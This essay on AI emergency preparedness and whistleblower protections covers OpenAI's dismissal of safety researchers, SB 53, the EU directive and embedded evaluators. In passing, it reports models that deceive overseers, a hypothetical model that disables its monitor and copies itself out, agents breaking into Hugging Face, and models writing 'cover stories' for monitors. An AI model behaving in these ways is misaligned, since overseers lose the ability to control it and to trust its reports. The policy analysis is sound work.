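Officials can seek out warnings instead of waiting for companies to bring them. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) recommended that a US agency regularly interview employees of the leading AI companies, as agencies already do in nuclear security and aviation. They suggested CISA or the government's AI Safety Institute for this role.

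They based this on three invented scenarios: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model, and users get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each, they asked how the government would notice, how it could respond, and what it lacked.

In the loss-of-control scenario, a company's new model speeds up AI research tenfold. Competitors are close behind, so the company lets the model take over much of the research. Tests suggest it can almost reliably deceive the scientists who oversee it. It generally behaves like a helpful assistant, but the evaluators don't think they could tell whether it was lying. A few employees are alarmed and expect their managers to continue anyway. They could warn the government, but they don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously.

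An official who has only the company's written summary might miss how alarmed its employees are. Developers choose the wording of the reports they owe the EU and California, whereas an official who interviews employees can ask follow-up questions. Interviews might also bring out worries that employees avoid putting in writing for fear of lawsuits. But the interviewer's notes would be documents too, and employees who expect a manager or a plaintiff's lawyer to read them may be as guarded as they are in email.

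Wasil and colleagues made nine other recommendations, including an expert hotline, government auditors stationed inside AI companies, response plans with agreed triggers, and regular drills.

The government has since done more testing than interviewing. The AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed in 2024 to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The White House then told the centre to delete its announcement and stop communicating with the public, according to a CNN story carried by KQ2. For a time, the centre couldn't attend meetings with other agencies.

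The June order doesn't mention regular interviews. The Congressional Research Service expected that companies in the voluntary framework might face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and safety tests, which would be similar to such interviews. The seven withheld pages may show whether officials ask employees about risk scenarios.

Auditing has made more progress. Six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). In early December they agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month, and to set minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). But each company will choose its own auditor, whereas Wasil and colleagues wanted the government to send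 them, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. A bipartisan House bill from July would go further and require audits by firms that the Commerce Department has accredited (Reuters, 2026, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*).

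## The OpenAI dismissals and the rules on who may share a warning

Outside auditors depend on what employees are free to tell them. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, and one says the company objected to how he had communicated with an evaluator it had invited in.

Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which was investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Mikita Balesni also worked on that investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. The Wall Street Journal reported their dismissals on 1 October, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. The three published a letter on 8 October, and OpenAI answered it the next day.

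### What each side says

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link that pattern to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It did not say what any of the three had done.

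Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, orally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang wrote that OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for accessing an executive's email. Balesni wrote that he believed the company had dismissed all three of them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni give more detail in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Wang had access to the executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove her access, but it hadn't. When she clicked on a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni was working with people outside OpenAI on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything, kept his managers informed and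 understood that senior people supported the work. All three deny leaking the information behind a September article in The Information about a technique that could make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but they say OpenAI never raised it with them.

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the researchers, and the reasons Korbak and Wang say they heard concern the handling of information. The two sides disagree about whether the researchers broke a rule and whether a clear rule existed. OpenAI refers to "clear policies", while the letter says that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time". These statements could both be true, because a company can have a clear general policy on confidential material without having decided how much the employee dealing with an auditor may explain over the phone.

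It looks suspicious that all three worked on safety and that at least two dealt closely with outsiders. But a company searching for the source of a leak will look hardest at people who talk to outsiders, and may find unrelated breaches along the way. OpenAI also has ordinary reasons, such as privacy and possible lawsuits, not to publish a personnel file. It could have asked its board's Safety and Security Committee, one of the bodies the researchers sent their letter to, to read the file and state publicly whether it agreed with the decision. Without a review like that, outsiders have no good way to choose between the two accounts.

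The researchers' claim that the dismissals frightened their former colleagues is easier to believe, although it also comes from only one side. Wang wrote that anyone at OpenAI who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". People who are unsure what the rules forbid tend to avoid things the rules allow, as many American officials did with chemical plants' worst-case scenarios.

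### The disputes of 2024

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. Woo and Palazzolo reported in April 2024 that it had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov (*OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). The dismissals followed an internal investigation, according to Silicon UK, but it was not clear what the two had allegedly leaked.

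In an interview that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies stealing its secrets, and had shared it with members of the board after a security incident. He said OpenAI gave him a formal warning for sharing it and, when it later dismissed him, told him the memo was the reason he was being fired and not just warned again. The alleged leak, by his account, was a brainstorming document about safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing the sensitive parts. OpenAI replied that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal, and it disputed his description of its security.

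In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman apologised and said the company had never taken anyone's shares back. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind *AI 2027*, had refused to sign. He told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of human-level AI, and that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what they could publish.

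Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter that June asking for a "right to warn". They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, while many of the dangers that worried them involved nothing illegal. They wanted each company to set up an anonymous channel to its board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. In return they accepted that employees should use that channel first, but they thought employees should stay free to go to the public until it existed.

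### Who may receive a scenario

Suppose an engineer at an AI company in California writes a scenario in which an unreleased model disables the software that monitors it and copies itself to outside computers. The engineer's managers read it and do nothing. Whether the engineer can safely show it to anyone else depends on the law and on the recipient.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't cover contractors or a recruiter who happens to see the document. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the Act. A step-by-step scenario should help show that a danger is specific, which a bare estimate of 10% would not. But the company could reply that an invented sequence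 of events isn't evidence of a real danger, and a court would settle the question only after the employee had lost the job.

Because the attack on payment services may fall outside the Act's definition of catastrophic risk, an employee who reported that scenario to the state might have no protection under SB 53. California's general whistleblower law covers employees more widely, but it applies to suspected violations of the law.

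Where SB 53 does apply, its protections are fairly strong. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief their directors every quarter.

The EU directive that protects whistleblowers, including contractors and job applicants, has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It also requires a suspected breach, but an employee who knew that a company had left a serious danger out of its report to the AI Office might well have one to report. The AI Office's confidential channel is less useful to the Californian engineer, who could send it a report but could hardly expect a Californian court to apply European employment law.

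The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would fill some of these gaps. It would cover contractors and protect warnings about a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company had broken no law. It would also protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, a description that closely fits Aschenbrenner's memo. Employers could not make staff sign these rights away. If Congress does not pass the bill before its session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

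| Recipient | California's SB 53 | EU directive | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| A regulator | Protected if the report goes to the state attorney general or a federal authority | Protected | Protected, as is a report to Congress |
| An outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| A journalist | Not protected | Protected under certain conditions | Not protected |

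The European conditions for going to a journalist are strict but can be met. An employee must normally have reported to the authorities first and seen no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. They may go straight to the public if they reasonably believe that the public interest is in imminent danger, or that the authorities would probably not deal with the problem.

The row for outside evaluators matters most for AI. A manager may already have ignored the scenario, and a state attorney general's office may have nobody who can tell whether a model could disable its monitor. METR could probably tell, but none of the three protects an employee who sends METR the scenario without permission. Korbak had permission to talk to METR because it was part of his job, but by his account OpenAI later decided he had done it in the wrong way. The letter he and his colleagues wrote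 does not mention SB 53.

Companies' own procedures mostly direct staff warnings to recipients inside the company. Anthropic describes an alert system for incidents, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It promises confidentiality and no retaliation, but its description names no recipient outside the company. OpenAI has an anonymous hotline. Anthropic's agreement to let staff share confidential information about the intrusions with METR shows that a company can voluntarily permit outside disclosure, but it can also withdraw that permission. Legislators could make the permission more durable by extending the list of protected recipients to include evaluators that a company has already admitted, on condition that the evaluators keep the text confidential.

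### Evaluators inside OpenAI

The researchers had worried that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but it didn't. On 16 November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four groups that would assess OpenAI's models from inside, along with Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

Their access is narrower than the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised independent evaluators in September. Transluce, a nonprofit, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to what Altman described. Anthropic had by then given METR employee-level access to its internal systems, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*.

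The limits on conversation are the ones that affect the engineer with the scenario. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo has a list of approved OpenAI employees. Its staff must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who isn't on the list would therefore have to assume that OpenAI would hear about the approach.

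Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger called thezvi earlier, quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The rule is sensible because an employee may be mistaken or repeating gossip. Apollo may say publicly when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so OpenAI can't quietly suppress a claim. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable.

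In its six-week pilot, Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI refused, a condition that METR's early reviews of Anthropic would have benefited from too.

OpenAI told NPR that there were no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors could ask to speak to more employees, and that it expected to deepen the arrangement. OpenAI deserves some credit for starting. It had supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, but training data, monitoring records and conversations with researchers reveal much more than a model alone. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but thought it fell short of Altman's promise. A month earlier, Koch (2026) had argued in *The White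 House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals exposed the risks of leaving oversight to the companies. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so is hardly neutral, but OpenAI did choose both the assessors and the terms.

### Two dozen anonymous sources

Eight days after OpenAI's announcement, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported the fears of more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said many employees no longer believed the newest internal models could be released safely. The sources said the models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profits before safety.

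OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed training a recent model to allow more security work.

The narrowness of the official channels may explain these leaks. After the dismissals, someone who had hoped to show a worrying result to METR might have decided that an anonymous call to a reporter was safer. Neither SB 53 nor any other law specifically protects such a call, but a caller whom nobody identifies doesn't need protection. The "right to warn" letter had more or less predicted this by asking for freedom to go public wherever a company had no adequate channel.

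The evidence for the explanation is mixed. Some Anthropic employees were also afraid, although Anthropic had given METR much wider access and lets at least 200 of its own employees read its unredacted risk reports. Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger had made their warnings publicly, under their own names, before OpenAI dismissed anyone. The models had also become much more capable that autumn, which would have alarmed people whatever the rules. One would need to know how many of the sources had first tried an official channel, and what happened when they did, to separate these causes.

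Some of them probably wanted the public to help decide whether a company should train its next model at all, which no evaluator could arrange. That decision is one for governments and voters as well as engineers, and a confidential meeting with METR won't satisfy an employee who wants the public involved. Wider official channels would be most useful to an employee who has a specific scenario and wants a competent outsider to check it.

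That employee's warning would also be more useful to the public once someone had checked it. The anonymous accounts contain a threat model and a lot of fear, but no sequence of events that a reader could test. By contrast, METR had published a report earlier in November on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. NPR noted that the report led to calls for regulation, and anyone who doubted its conclusion could read how METR had reached it.

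### The case for punishing unauthorised sharing

A company that wants its staff to write candidly has to control where the documents go. If each employee could decide alone that a scenario was safe to send out, managers would soon show the candid version to fewer people, much as Facebook did after Frances Haugen's leak. Anthropic sets its own minimum of 200 readers and could lower it after a damaging leak. The people who lost access would mostly be employees who had leaked nothing and might have spotted a mistake.

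The dismissed researchers supply some evidence for this view. They deny any involvement in the article in The Information and write that it undermined their efforts to get several companies to agree not to build models that nobody can monitor. Such talks depend on each company trusting the others with details it would not publish. Whoever leaked the story may have meant to help the same cause.

An evaluator, like a government, can also lose the text to thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks from that year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. But an evaluator that works with several developers may hold unpublished material from all of them, which a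 thief could steal without attacking each company separately.

These are good reasons to punish somebody who knowingly breaks a clear rule, but much weaker reasons to punish somebody whose job was to talk to an evaluator and who misjudged how much to say, if that is what happened. Dismissing such a person protects few secrets and teaches the next person in that job to answer METR's questions as briefly as possible.

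Restricting a document to fewer readers doesn't reliably prevent leaks either. A leaker among ten readers is far easier to identify than one among 200, so a short list should deter people who have the document from leaking it. But people left off the list can still hear about it from colleagues, and may pass on a vaguer and more alarming version. The company can then end up denying a rumour that sharing the document would have corrected.

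The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such a rule could, for example, allow METR's contact at OpenAI to answer any question about an incident under investigation but require them to get approval before sending a document. OpenAI could publish the rule without revealing anything about a model, and Korbak's successor would know in advance which conversations could lead to dismissal.
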